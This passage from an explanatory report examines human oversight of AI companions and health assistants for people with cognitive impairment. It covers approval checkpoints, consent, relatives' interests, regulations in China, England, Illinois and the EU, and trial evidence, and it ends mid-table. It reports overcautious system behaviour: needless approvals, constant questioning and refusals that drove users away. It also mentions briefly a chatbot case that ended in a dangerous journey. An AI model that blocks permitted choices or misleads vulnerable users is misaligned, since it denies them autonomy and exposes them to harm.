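Checkpoints on the user's own actions are more contentious. In *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 45 people with cognitive impairment who used AI systems for health questions, memory training, health tracking or company. The impairment was mild in 22, moderate in 12 and severe in 11. The researchers interviewed 31 people directly. For the other 14, including everyone with severe impairment, they interviewed a caregiver. The paper lists eight of these caregivers as relatives and six as doctors.

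Many of the systems brought in another person before the user could act on the AI's output, a practice Meng and colleagues call "human oversight embedding". One told a 70-year-old man that he shouldn't decide alone and asked him to show the content to his daughter. He gave her his phone, and she read the content and told him what to do. Some health apps sent abnormal readings straight to caregivers. Others required a relative's approval before the user could change important settings.

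In the strictest example, a 60-year-old man with mild impairment wanted to change the time of a reminder. He thought he could just press the button, but the system required a family member to confirm the change by face recognition.

These arrangements leave the user with different amounts of control. The man whose phone told him to consult his daughter could have ignored the advice. Someone whose readings go to a caregiver may not know that any were abnormal. Users cannot forget or ignore a face check, but they have to wait if the relative is at work. The check also doesn't show whether the relative thought about the request, since it confirms only that they were there.

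### Accountability and dignity

The caregivers valued these checkpoints because a person took responsibility for the decision. One physician said that users felt more secure because doctors, at least, are accountable. Another worried about chatbots giving vulnerable people wrong or unsuitable information and wanted to stop it at the source.

Almost all the participants with mild impairment, and many with moderate impairment, described problems with the safeguards. A 67-year-old man resented having to consult his family and get approval for things he could decide himself. "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity," he said. But he accepted limits on what the AI could say. He had trusted a health chatbot more because it would not diagnose his dizziness and told him to contact a doctor.

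Others minded the effort. A 66-year-old woman said tasks she could once do alone now took many steps and involved other people, and that the features meant to help her had become "big barriers". The man who needed a second face also disliked the system's constant questions. He said he wanted to chat with an AI like a normal person and that this kind of care was suffocating him.

Meng and colleagues connect these complaints to the "dignity of risk", a principle that Tanis and Lewis applied to AI in 2020. It holds that people with cognitive disabilities should be able to make their own choices and take reasonable risks, rather than be shielded from every possible harm. Most adults can buy a bad sofa or miss a television programme without asking permission. People who lose that freedom because of a diagnosis are worse off, even if their choices would have caused no harm.

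Excessive checks can also make people less safe. The 60-year-old man said he no longer wanted to use the system when it kept questioning him after he was tired. Someone who gives up on a restrictive health app may turn to a general-purpose chatbot that never involves the family, much as some of Shi and colleagues' interviewees switched chatbots after a refusal.

The case for protection is just as serious. The dignity of risk assumes that a person understands the risk well enough to choose it. A man who moves his tablet reminder because he has confused morning with evening has not chosen a risk, and his impairment may keep him from noticing the mistake. Explaining the danger may not help either. A safeguard that depended on understanding would have failed for a 68-year-old woman with mild impairment, who said of a warning to leave a matter to her family, "I didn't fully understand, but I stopped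 anyway."

Acting without approval can also do far more harm than waiting for it. Waiting for a daughter's approval may take an afternoon and hurt a man's pride, but a double dose of a heart medicine can kill him. Relatives usually have to deal with the results, and Thongbue Wongbandue's family had no way to stop a journey they knew was dangerous. Requiring approval may even preserve some independence if a worried family would otherwise take the phone away, since a man who needs help to change one setting can still use the rest of the phone.

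Much of the conflict comes from applying the same check to every decision. Suppose a man changes 100 reminders in a year, of which ten concern medicines, and two of those ten changes would be dangerous. Checking every change would interrupt him needlessly 98 times, while checking only the medicine changes would do so eight times and still cover both dangerous ones. For the other 90, the system could tell his daughter afterwards, or make the change after an hour unless she objects.

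Meng and colleagues recommend letting users find out which decisions need oversight and why, and say which ones they think they can make themselves. Systems could also relax the checks for people who repeatedly show good judgement in low-stakes matters. Nobody has tested these proposals. The study has no records of what relatives approved or refused, so it cannot show how many harmful actions the checkpoints prevented. The interviewers asked participants which decisions felt like their own and which did not, and this may have encouraged complaints about lost control.

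### When nobody complains

Meng and colleagues heard about people with severe impairment only from caregivers, who reported almost no complaints from them. The researchers warn against taking this as a sign that the safeguards suited these people. One caregiver said of a woman, "She just does whatever she's told," which does not show whether she agreed, had given up objecting or did not understand that she had a choice.

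There are more benign explanations for the absence of complaints. People with severe impairment used AI less often and for simpler tasks, so they had fewer chances to get frustrated. Relatives also handled much of the interaction, and one man's family did the clicking while he followed along. Expectations can change too. A 69-year-old man with moderate impairment said that limited information would once have made him angry, but was now "just right for me". His lack of complaints seems to reflect real satisfaction, but he was well enough to express it.

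If a checkpoint gives control to caregivers, evaluating the system with a caregiver satisfaction survey is a problem because the people who gained control are rating the change. Meng and colleagues suggest also measuring how often users start an interaction themselves, challenge the AI's suggestions or change them. For someone who no longer speaks much, a care home could record whether they push the tablet away or walk off. Strict protection may still be right for that person, but the family should justify it by the risks and not by the lack of protest.

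### What care partners did in 26 homes

The interviews show how people felt about having relatives involved, but not how much work it took. Zubatiy and colleagues' smart-speaker studies provide better evidence of that work. Twenty-six pairs, each a person with mild cognitive impairment and a care partner, had a device at home for ten weeks. The researchers ran three consecutive rounds and interviewed the pairs at the end.

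The logs contain 9,328 interactions, or about five a day per home. Both members of each pair mostly used functions that needed no preparation, such as music and other entertainment. Personalised functions, such as reminders and calendar entries, were potentially more useful to someone with a failing memory, but they depended largely on the care partners. The care partners often took over the spoken commands too, instead of repeatedly teaching the exact wording.

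The care partners therefore did more work at first, hoping to do less later. When a function worked, they described relief and said the device had taken over some of the care and supervision. Zubatiy and colleagues do not report how many hours the setup took or saved. Many care partners were older adults themselves and were finding it harder to keep up with the other person's needs.

Usage figures can hide this burden. The researchers had treated frequent use as a sign of success, and a care partner's commands counted even if the person with impairment never spoke to the device. But the logs also included every failed command, and some of the heaviest users were unhappy. A company that looked only at the total might have considered a household a success when a wife had spent the evening repeating the same command.

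Seven of the pairs also used Mathur and colleagues' medication check-ins, first for four weeks and then, after a revision, for another 16. The designers report that people accepted the check-ins and that the approach may have reduced the risk of double doses. Yet about 38% of the interactions arose from misunderstandings. *It feels like hard work trying to talk to it* (Mathur, Zubatiy and colleagues, 2025) examines how users tried to repair these misunderstandings. People repeated themselves, rephrased their answers or explained that their schedule had changed, but the device could not use the new information.

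The hospital programme that recruited these seven pairs calls relatives "carepartners" to signal a mutual partnership. The technology made the partnership less equal because only one person in each pair could reliably operate it.

LLMs should reduce this work because they do not require exact commands. Zubatiy and colleagues are now placing an LLM-based assistant, Robin, in the apartments of older adults who live independently in an assisted living community. It speaks to each person twice a day, at times they choose, and can mention the weather, reminders or community activities. Users can add reminders without a care partner. The study is at an early stage, and its participants do not have mild cognitive impairment. If such an assistant later serves people with memory loss, relatives may spend less time giving commands and more time checking whether what it says is true.

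### Consent that needs renewing

A person's ability to agree to these arrangements can change while they are in use, since many people with mild cognitive impairment develop dementia within five years. Mathur and colleagues cite estimates that about 15% do so in a little over two years and 38% in five. Mazuz and Yamazaki give a higher annual rate, which would imply 47 to 56% in five years.

Users may also need to consent to several things. A woman may know whether she wants to talk to a robot today but not understand what it means for a company to store her voice. She may be happy for her son to manage her calendar but unwilling to let him read what she tells a chatbot. A single signature cannot record these differences, and asking about each point separately would show which ones she still understands.

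Meng and colleagues obtained written consent from participants, and also from a caregiver when a participant's capacity was limited. This protects people who cannot weigh the risks, but a relative's signature does not show that the person wants to take part on a particular day. The agitated woman in the robot study had a caregiver and a consent procedure, but neither could establish whether she wanted to take part that day. A sensible rule would be to stop the session when the person refuses, even if the consent form has been signed.

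Families can prepare for later decisions by discussing them while the person can still explain what they want. *Preliminary Efficacy of Let's Talk Tech* reports on a tool that guides this discussion, which 29 people with mild Alzheimer's disease completed with the care partners they lived with. Afterwards, the care partners knew more about the person's preferences and felt better prepared to make decisions, with medium to large improvements. Better-prepared relatives may still make decisions that the person would not have approved of. *The "Let's Talk Tech" Tool to Support Decision Making About Technology Use* describes a randomised trial designed to compare the tool with usual care in 120 pairs.

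The tool is a web application that each pair uses once, but technology and people's wishes can both change afterwards. Someone who agreed to a speaker that sets timers has not agreed to an LLM that remembers her conversations. Families could repeat the discussion after a new diagnosis, after a major change to the software, or when the person starts refusing sessions. An earlier statement can still guide decisions that the person no longer understands, such as who may read a summary.

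Meng and colleagues suggest that software could adjust its level of protection automatically, based on signs such as slower responses, changes in how the person interacts, or expressions of frustration. They say clinicians should help set this up. Their caution is justified, because a person may answer slowly after a bad night or with a flat hearing-aid battery. If the software then required a relative's approval for more decisions, the person would lose rights without anyone having decided to take them away. It would be safer for the software to prompt a review and leave the decision to the person, the family and a clinician.

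### Relatives with interests of their own

All these arrangements depend on the relative being honest, well informed and on the user's side. Most probably are, but even a loving relative may leave things out. In a study of AI-led interviews to help diagnose dementia, *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2025), relatives and other informants withheld sensitive information when the patient was in the same interview. A daughter who fills in a robot's profile beside her father may likewise omit his drinking or the death he never talks about, though the robot may need to know about these subjects to avoid them.

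A daughter could fill in her father's profile alone, but then he could not correct it. Families also disagree about the past. A second wife may leave out photographs of the first to spare her husband or herself pain. The robot would then help him remember a version of his life that she had edited. A facilitator could go through the photographs and stories with the father and let his daughter privately list subjects that upset him.

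A more ordinary conflict arises when relatives choose settings for their own convenience. A son who is alerted whenever his mother's readings are abnormal may raise the alert threshold so that he can sleep. A tired husband may turn off a companion robot because its voice annoys him, even though his wife enjoys it. A relative may also tighten the settings after one frightening incident and never loosen them. Meng and colleagues argue that approval systems are designed to favour the caregiver's judgement over the user's wishes, even when the user has mild impairment and can explain what they want.

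A relative who controls what the AI does may be the person harming the user. A nephew who steals from his aunt could use a checkpoint to block a call to her bank, or read the log to find out whom she has told. None of these studies reports such a case, but their methods would rarely find one. Zhao and colleagues required a willing caregiver, and Meng and colleagues interviewed caregivers who spoke for the user. AI-Care confirms that a caregiver has a valid link to the user before it acts, but this does not show whether the caregiver can be trusted with the access.

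Users who are still able to choose should decide who approves their requests, and name a second person who can review that person's decisions. They should also be able to see which requests a relative has refused. Nobody should need a relative's approval to contact a doctor, a social worker or a helpline, because they may need help with a problem that relative is causing.

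## Rules that require a human to step in

In nearly every case so far, a human was involved because a researcher, organisation or family chose to provide one. Some governments now regulate that choice. England has guidance on AI in social care, China has rules for AI companions, Illinois has a law on AI in therapy, and the European Union's AI Act includes a general duty of human oversight.

A hypothetical case helps to compare these rules. A care home offers its residents an AI phone companion like Meela at RiverSpring. At two in the morning, a resident who can't sleep calls it, talks about her late husband and says she wants to die. One care worker is awake in the building. The companion sends its alerts to a dashboard in an office that nobody will enter until eight.

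### China: a duty to contact someone

China's rules fit these sessions best. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services on 10 April 2026, which took effect on 15 July. They apply to services for the public in China that imitate a human personality and way of talking to provide continuing emotional interaction by text, voice or video. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) gives AI companions and virtual relationships as examples.

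The rules do not cover customer service, question-answering or study tools that involve no continuing emotional interaction. An older person who confides in a general-purpose chatbot every night may therefore have less protection than someone who uses a dedicated AI companion, depending on how regulators classify the chatbot.

When someone registers, the company must ask for their age and for a guardian or emergency contact, and it must then watch for danger. If a user shows extreme mood swings, the AI must promptly offer calming words and encourage the user to seek help. If the user is clearly in a life-threatening state, such as attempting suicide, or is suffering a serious financial loss, the company must intervene, for instance by providing assistance, and promptly contact the guardian or emergency contact. The rule on financial loss could help someone who tells an AI companion that they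 are sending their savings to a stranger.

For older users in particular, companies must give guidance on healthy use, display the risks prominently and respond promptly to requests for help.

The December 2025 draft was stricter and required a human to take over the conversation if a user clearly brought up self-harm (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The legal scholar Jeremy Daum objected that a stranger's sudden arrival in a conversation the user thought was private could make things worse. Takeover would also have been expensive for small companies, because keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time jobs, however rarely anyone needs them.

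The final measures do not expressly require a human to take over the conversation. A company could apparently meet the duty to contact someone with an automatic call or text, in which case a relative would be the first human to learn of the crisis. The final text also dropped a protection for older users. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI*, the draft would have stopped companies from simulating older users' relatives. The final ban on virtual relatives covers only minors.

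In the night-time case, the company would first have to decide whether the remark is serious enough to trigger the rule. A user who says "I want to die" may be planning suicide, or she may be grieving and exhausted but not intend to harm herself. A company that interprets the rule narrowly could offer comforting words without calling anyone.

If the software does call, the result depends on whom the resident named. Suppose it recognises such remarks 80% of the time, her daughter answers the phone at that hour 60% of the time, and the daughter then gets through to the home 90% of the time. Someone reaches the resident in 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 = about 43% of cases. If she had named the home's night line instead, and the care worker answers it 95% of the time, the figure is 0.8 × 0.95 = 76%. These numbers are illustrative, but the home could improve the odds just by helping residents fill in the form.

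The measures don't require the contact to have any training or give them any power to act. The home would also need the resident's clear consent before the company shared her conversations with staff, because the measures restrict sharing conversations with third parties.

Companies must carry out their own safety assessment when they launch a service and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment has to cover how they detect and respond to emergencies and how they protect older users. Regulators can order corrections, suspend new registrations or stop the service. The measures themselves set fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious violations or a refusal to correct them, and up to 200,000 yuan (under $30,000) if someone's life or health is harmed. For a large company, an order to stop the service would be a much bigger threat than the fine.

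### England: the care home answers for it afterwards

The Department for Education and the Department of Health and Social Care set out the UK government's position in *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care*, published on 20 November 2026. This is non-statutory guidance, so it creates no new legal duty. It applies only to England and is mainly for local authorities, although its principles extend to other organisations that provide care. The Scottish Government's *Interim Guidance on the use of AI in health and social care* (2026) encourages every organisation to set up an AI oversight group.

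The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026), the press release for the English guidance, lists professional oversight among the key principles. But its examples are all tools for staff, such as software that transcribes an assessment or translates a document. A social worker can correct a bad transcript before anyone relies on it, whereas an AI companion's reply reaches the resident immediately.

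England's care regulator, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), enforces older regulations that give care homes binding duties on safe care, dignity, consent and good governance. CQC's *Artificial intelligence in health and social care* (2026) explains how these duties apply to AI and says providers should continuously monitor and evaluate the AI's outputs, train the staff who use it and have a clear procedure for dealing with harm. CQC doesn't approve individual products. VODG's *AI in Adult Social Care*, a briefing for care providers, stresses that they remain accountable for decisions about the people they support, even when an AI tool is involved.

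CQC's principles do not specify who must be reachable overnight or what the resident would have to say for that person to go to her room. "Continuously monitored" could mean that a care worker gets alerts on a handset or that a manager reads a sample of summaries each month. If the resident harmed herself and the log contained an unread alert, CQC could investigate whether the home had failed to provide safe care. That risk is the home's main legal reason to move the alerts out of the locked office.

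The home may already have a suitable system. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Using AI in adult social care* (2026), a guide for care providers, describes acoustic monitors that alert staff to disturbances at night, so that staff don't have to wake residents with frequent checks. The companion's alerts could go to the device that receives these. Bradford Council has a similar system for Annie, an AI assistant for people seeking social care. According to the Local Government Association's *Bradford Council*, software flags conversations that raise a safeguarding concern, and the council keeps a full audit and automatic summaries.

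These duties fall on the care provider. If the same woman lived alone without a care service and bought the companion herself, CQC would have no provider to inspect, and its rules would not require anyone to respond to her remark.

Providers have found the regulatory position unclear. In October 2026, Lepone reported a charity's call for more help with using AI safely (*Care leaders lack regulatory clarity around AI governance, research finds*). The government intends the November guidance to be a single national reference point, and CQC is considering further guidance of its own.

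### Illinois: no AI therapist, even with a human watching

A narrower law in Illinois, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, has required since August 2025 that a licensed professional conduct any therapy offered to the public in the state. The professional may use AI for administrative work and for support such as preparing notes, but remains responsible for everything it produces. If the software records or transcribes the session, the client must first consent in writing.

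In Illinois, a professional who provides therapy may not let AI make therapeutic decisions, detect a client's emotions or communicate with the client therapeutically. The professional must review and approve any treatment plan that AI drafts. The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation.

The Illinois Act prohibits some conversations that other places would allow under supervision. In the Therabot trial, staff read every reply after the app had sent it. Even with that review, a company that sold Therabot as therapy in Illinois would probably break the law, because the software itself would be conducting the therapy.

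A companion that chats about baseball and the weather is not therapy, so the Act does not require a care home to have a human supervise it. The Act also exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that are not presented as therapy. But its definition of therapy includes services to improve someone's mental health, so a home would take a legal risk if it advertised its companion as a treatment for depression, perhaps citing scores like RiverSpring's.

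The Act does not require the company or the home to alert anyone to the resident's remark. If the AI counsels her for half an hour, that might count as unlicensed therapy. A company worried about the penalty could program the companion to recite a crisis number and change the subject, but several of the people Shi and colleagues interviewed would have experienced that as rejection. In either case, a care worker nearby would not know about the remark unless the home had arranged an alert for other reasons.

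### The EU: a capable overseer for other systems

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that human overseers can understand the system's limits, spot malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

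These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's high-risk list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval. On that timetable, a care home does not have to comply with Article 14 in December 2026.

Most companions would remain outside Article 14 even after those dates. The high-risk list includes hiring, credit scoring and the triage of emergency calls, but not companionship. A companion could qualify as high-risk if its maker sold it as a medical device, or if it inferred emotions from biometric data such as the sound of a voice. A companion would therefore need a trained overseer if it detected despair in the resident's tone of voice, but not if it detected despair only from the words "I want to die."

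Even a companion on the list would not need someone listening at every moment. Article 14 is also mainly about controlling the software. An overseer who used the stop button during this call would end the only conversation the resident was having, when she needs somebody to come to her room. A home could include that in its own procedure, but Article 14 does not explicitly require it.

Other parts of the Act already protect users of AI companions to some extent. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age or disability to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. Since August 2026 companies have also had to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious. Neither provision requires a person to attend to the resident at night.

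### Contacts that users choose for themselves

Some companies have begun to offer alerts that no law requires. In May 2026 OpenAI launched an optional feature called Trusted Contact for adults who use ChatGPT. The user nominates another adult, who must accept the invitation. If software detects a possible risk of serious self-harm, ChatGPT encourages the user to contact that person and warns that OpenAI may notify the trusted contact. Trained staff then review the case. If they agree it is serious, OpenAI sends the contact a short message without a transcript. The company said it aimed to complete these reviews within an hour.

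After-session review with escalation to a friend or relative avoids Daum's objection to a stranger taking over, and the user has agreed to it in advance. But it works only if the user has set it up. Several of Shi and colleagues' interviewees used chatbots because they did not want to burden anyone they knew, so they might never nominate a contact. Someone with dementia may need a relative's help to complete the invitation, or may later forget agreeing to the escalation.

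OpenAI gave no rates of missed crises or false alarms when it launched the feature, but a high share of false alarms may explain why it uses human reviewers. In October 2025 the company estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users, or 150 in every 100,000, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the software detected 90% of those 150 people and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, it would flag 135 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, so only about one flag in eight would be right.

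If reviewers reject 95% of the false flags and pass on 90% of the true ones, messages go to the contacts of about 120 people at real risk and 50 others. Roughly 70% of the messages are now justified, but nearly 30 of the 150 people at risk are missed, about half of them because a reviewer wrongly rejected the flag. Apart from OpenAI's 0.15%, these rates are made up, and the calculation assumes that everyone has nominated a contact.

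An alert limited to self-harm would also not have helped Thongbue Wongbandue, because he was planning a visit, not suicide. If the review took an hour, the care home resident's contact would have received the alert at about three in the morning, although the care worker could have reached her in two minutes.

### Whether a required human is only a formality

A rule can require a human to step in without giving that person the time, skill or power to help. The care worker in the example may be turning another resident in bed when the alert arrives. She may never have learned how to talk to someone who is suicidal, and she may have no clinician to call before morning. Experiments with radiologists and other people supervising AI suggest that people overlook its mistakes even when checking is their main task.

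There are some early signs of this problem in local government. *LOTI looks at 'humans in the loop' in AI deployments* (Say) reports that councils are increasingly designating an official to review an AI system's output, and describes a London research project on how to make the role work. The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 39 social workers in 17 councils for a study of transcription tools. Their views on who was responsible for oversight varied widely, according to *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026). A care worker with a distressed resident has a harder task and less time for it than those social workers, who could correct a document at a desk.

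Time for human oversight may be the hardest thing for a rule to guarantee. CQC lists the extra workload of oversight among AI's risks, while the government promotes AI in care chiefly as a way to save time. In a pilot in Swindon, an AI tool cut the average assessment conversation from 90 minutes to 30 and the write-up from four hours to an hour and a half. This saves council social workers three and a half hours per assessment, but nobody has reserved any of that time for supervising AI companions at night.

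Defenders of these rules reply that naming a person creates accountability even if the supervision is imperfect. If nobody is named, the software company can say it sent the alert, and the home can say nobody was supposed to be watching the dashboard. A manager named in the procedure has a reason to ask where the alerts go at night, and an inspector knows whom to question. The physicians and relatives in Meng and colleagues' study valued human checkpoints for much the same reason.

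This reply is convincing if the named person can change the arrangement. A manager can move the alerts to a handset, pay for training or withdraw the companion at night. If the home names the night care worker, she will take the blame for a system she did not choose and cannot change. Isabelle Trowler, the Department for Education's chief social worker, says organisations are responsible for governing and supporting AI. This is fairer to the care worker and more likely to get the dashboard moved.

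The resident needs rules that cover her AI companion and require a trained person to step in, but the existing rules don't do both. China's measures cover her companion and require someone to be contacted, but that person could be an untrained daughter asleep 200 miles away. The AI Act requires overseers with training and authority, but that requirement probably doesn't apply to her companion.

A home can test its own arrangement without waiting for a better law. Once a month, a manager could ring the companion at night from a test account, say the words that should bring help, and time how long someone takes to knock on the door. Twelve 15-minute tests would take three hours a year. A record of them would give CQC much better evidence than a policy that names a responsible person, and an unanswered test would show the home what to fix before a resident made the same call.

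## Whether human support changes results

Rules that require human oversight assume that it helps. A care home can time how quickly someone answers an alarm, but response times don't show whether supervision makes residents less lonely or depressed. To find out, researchers have to compare people who use an AI with support to similar people who use it without support. They have made such comparisons for online therapy courses, including one in older adults, but the main recent reviews report none for older adults using LLM systems.

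### Reviews without a control group

*Research on patient-facing chatbots based on large language models* (Johnson, Duin and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which people aged 60 or over used an LLM chatbot for their health, wellbeing or lifestyle. It is a living review, which the team will update every two years. The first search ended in May 2025 and found nine studies of 8 to 28 people each, with a median of 12. Most used interviews, alone or with questionnaires, to find out whether people liked the chatbot and could use it. None tested clinical effectiveness or followed a chatbot in full operation as part of people's care.

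The review also can't separate supervised from unsupervised use. Johnson and colleagues recorded whether each study had adapted its chatbot for older adults, but a "yes" in their table could mean larger text, adjusted speech speed or a researcher's presence. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* (Zhang and Qin, 2026) mapped 32 studies published between 2020 and 2026 and found that generative AI was still less mature than voice assistants and companion robots.

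There are enough studies of older kinds of conversational AI to pool their results. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* (Satake, Costello and colleagues, 2026) combined studies of older people without cognitive impairment who used robots, voice assistants, chatbots or on-screen characters. Loneliness fell by 0.35 standard deviations across ten studies (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52), and depression fell by 0.46 across nine (0.33 to 0.60). Real differences between the studies, rather than chance, accounted for about 47% of the variation in the loneliness results and 36% in the depression results.

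These effects are small to moderate. People improved by an average of 1.3 points on the most common depression questionnaire, which is scored out of 15. Satake and colleagues note that one person's score has to change by about 1.95 points to be distinguishable from measurement error, even by a lenient standard.

Every pooled figure compares people with their own earlier scores, so it includes any benefit from the attention of whoever set up the device, as well as regression to the mean, which could also explain part of RiverSpring's results. No study blinded its outcome raters to who had used the AI. The article describes devices, settings and durations but not who was in the room. The word "autonomous" in its title describes the software, so a robot that ran by itself while a nurse sat beside the user could still qualify.

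Robots appeared to reduce loneliness more than other devices (0.48 against 0.27), although the confidence intervals overlapped. Someone usually has to bring a robot, switch it on and take it away, so the difference may be due to extra human company. The one LLM study in the review did not report the averages needed for pooling.

### Eight randomised trials

Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026) included only randomised controlled trials in *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults*. They found eight, with 611 participants in total. Across seven of these trials, people who used the agents ended up 0.25 standard deviations less depressed than the controls (0.02 to 0.48), with little variation between trials. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen user would be less depressed than a randomly chosen control about 57% of the time, compared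 with 50% if the agents had no effect.

This effect is about half the size of the before-and-after improvement that Satake and colleagues found. The two reviews cover different studies, but one would expect such a gap if some people would have improved anyway.

Gou and colleagues pooled only three trials on loneliness, with 190 people in total. The combined estimate favoured the technology by 0.67 standard deviations, but the confidence interval ran from a benefit of 2.57 to a harm of 1.23, and 89% of the variation came from differences between the trials. These results cannot show whether the technology helps with loneliness.

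The table lists the trials and what the review states about human facilitators.

| Trial | People | Technology | Sessions | Facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 2015 | 142 | Computer program for cognitive training | 20 minutes, twice a week for 12 weeks | Not stated |
| New Zealand, 2017 | 24 | Companion robot | 30 minutes, 2–3 times a week at day care, plus use at home, for 6 weeks | Not stated |
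| Australia, 2020 | 43 | PARO, a robot seal | 30 minutes, 5 days a week for 6 weeks | None |
| South Korea, 2021 | 135 | Humanoid robot for cognitive training | 60 minutes, twice a week for 6 weeks | Not stated |
| UK, 2022 | 33 | Socially assistive robot | 3 hours, 6 times a week for 2 weeks | Not stated |
| Taiwan, 2024 | 118 | PARO, in groups | 30 minutes, once a week for 6 weeks | Not stated |
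| South Korea, 2025 | 66 | Social robot | 50 minutes, twice a week for 6 weeks | Not stated |
| United States, 2025 | 50 | Voice assistant | Twice a day and as needed for 12 weeks | Not stated |

The review therefore identifies one trial as unfacilitated and leaves unclear whether the other seven were facilitated. It also provides little information about conversation, since PARO responds to touch and speech with movements and seal noises, and the Spanish program was a set of computer exercises. The three trials of PARO and the Spanish program alone account for 303 of the 611 people.

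Gou and colleagues also found that technology for cognitive training reduced depression (0.40), while companionship technology had no clear effect (0.07). They suggest this is because AI is still poor at empathy. Instructors may also explain part of the difference, if an hour-long training class is more likely to have one than a session with a companion robot.

### What "unfacilitated" can mean

*A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* (Inoue, Kono and colleagues, 2026) describes what staff did when they were not supposed to facilitate. In six Japanese group homes for people with dementia, staff put the PARO robot on a table in the common room, announced "PARO is here" and invited residents to play with it. They could help someone reach the robot or step in if one person monopolised it, but were otherwise to stay out. After an hour, they took the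 robot away. The researchers used an audio recorder to check what happened.

The researchers randomly assigned homes to hold these sessions once or three times a week for a month, and analysed data from 85 residents. Staff-reported burden from residents' symptoms fell by 3.3 points more in the homes with three sessions a week (0.3 to 6.3). The symptoms also improved more in those homes, but that difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.068). The researchers reported no harm to residents.

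More time with PARO may therefore help even when staff mostly don't take part. But the trial included only six homes, residents in the homes with three sessions had less severe symptoms to begin with, and the care workers who rated the residents presumably knew how often the robot came. The pandemic also ended the trial early. No home had facilitated sessions, so the trial doesn't show whether staff participation would have helped more. PARO is also much easier to use without a facilitator than an LLM, because it only makes seal noises and can't give false advice about medication.

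### AI as an addition to a therapist's work

Chan and colleagues reviewed 40 studies in dementia care and recommend using conversational AI to supplement therapist-led work. They want clinicians to choose suitable clients, set task difficulty and watch for bad reactions.

This is a cautious reading of weak evidence. Only eight of the 40 studies were randomised trials, and none of their results had a low risk of bias. Of the other 32 studies, 25 had a serious or critical risk. The best cognitive result came from a Korean trial in which people with dementia who used a social robot gained 3.9 points on a 30-point test, while the control group barely changed. As the review describes them, none of the eight trials compared a therapist working alone with a therapist working with AI. The recommendation rests mainly on the lack of evidence that AI can do the job alone and on the shortage of clinicians'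 time.

Two of the trials compared a robot with a person. In one, eight people with mild cognitive impairment had similar brain activity whether a robot or a human led their training. In the other, 14 people with Alzheimer's disease remembered planned tasks equally well with a robot and with a caregiver, and paid more attention to the robot. Trials this small can detect only very large differences, so they don't establish that a robot is as good as a person.

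Chan and colleagues label nearly every system "automated", even a Pepper robot that a person operated remotely while it led group gymnastics in a Japanese nursing home. Because Pepper demonstrated the movements, care staff could help individual residents. Staff spent 3.6% of their time on the floor talking with residents at first and 6.3% two weeks later, although the increase was not statistically significant. If residents in such a study became happier, the cause could be the robot, its operator or the extra conversation with staff.

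The review would also probably miss trials that compared the same chatbot with and without a facilitator, the comparison that matters most for supervision. Chan and colleagues excluded studies that compared one conversational AI with another, and that rule might have excluded such trials.

### The facilitator or the AI

Suppose a researcher visits a group of lonely men twice a week to supervise their conversations with a robot. She asks how they slept, helps them with the microphone and stays for tea. After six weeks they are less lonely than men who had neither the robot nor the visits. If she compared only these two groups, she would credit the robot, although the visits alone might explain the difference in loneliness. The visits are a confound, meaning a second difference between the groups that could have caused the result.

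*Voice-Based Remote Care Program for Vulnerable Older Adults in a Rural Community* (2025) followed 100 older adults in a Korean county for six months. Each had a smart speaker that asked daily questions, and each received five automated check-up calls. Health centre staff installed the speakers in people's homes, taught people to use them, and phoned anyone who had not answered for about three days. Staff also reviewed the call results every month. Depression fell by 1.7 points on the PHQ-9, but the study had no control group. People on the waiting list in the Therabot trial improved by more than that without the chatbot, although they had probably started out more depressed and so had more room to improve.

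*Tailored internet-delivered cognitive behavior therapy for depression in older adults* reports on 101 people aged 65 or over. Half took a ten-week online therapy course with a clinician's guidance, and the other half received supportive contact without any therapy techniques. Both groups became less depressed. The therapy group improved more on two of three questionnaires, by 0.78 and 0.53 standard deviations, but this advantage was smaller than in earlier trials. The researchers think this is probably because their control group also received support.

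In *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Self-Help Guided by Lay Providers* (Landreville, Grenier and colleagues, 2023), 75 anxious people aged 60 or over used a self-help manual and had a weekly support call from someone without professional training. They improved, while 75 people on a waiting list stayed about the same. This is encouraging for care homes that rely on volunteers, but this trial, too, can't separate the effect of the calls from that of the manual.

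Some robot researchers have dealt with part of the confound by giving the control group an activity too. *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia* lists trials that compared the robot PARO with reading, or with crafts, films and bingo. This helps separate the robot's effect from the effect of having something to do. To separate it from the effect of staff attention as well, both groups must get the same amount of that attention.

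### A trial with four groups

To fully separate the effect of the AI from that of the facilitator, researchers would randomly assign people to AI alone, AI with a facilitator, a facilitator alone or usual care. The facilitator-alone group would spend as much time with the same facilitator as the group that had both, perhaps looking through the same photographs.

The table shows three imaginary outcomes, in points of improvement on a depression scale.

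| Group | The facilitator does the work | The AI does the work | Only the combination works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| AI alone | 2 | 6 | 2 |
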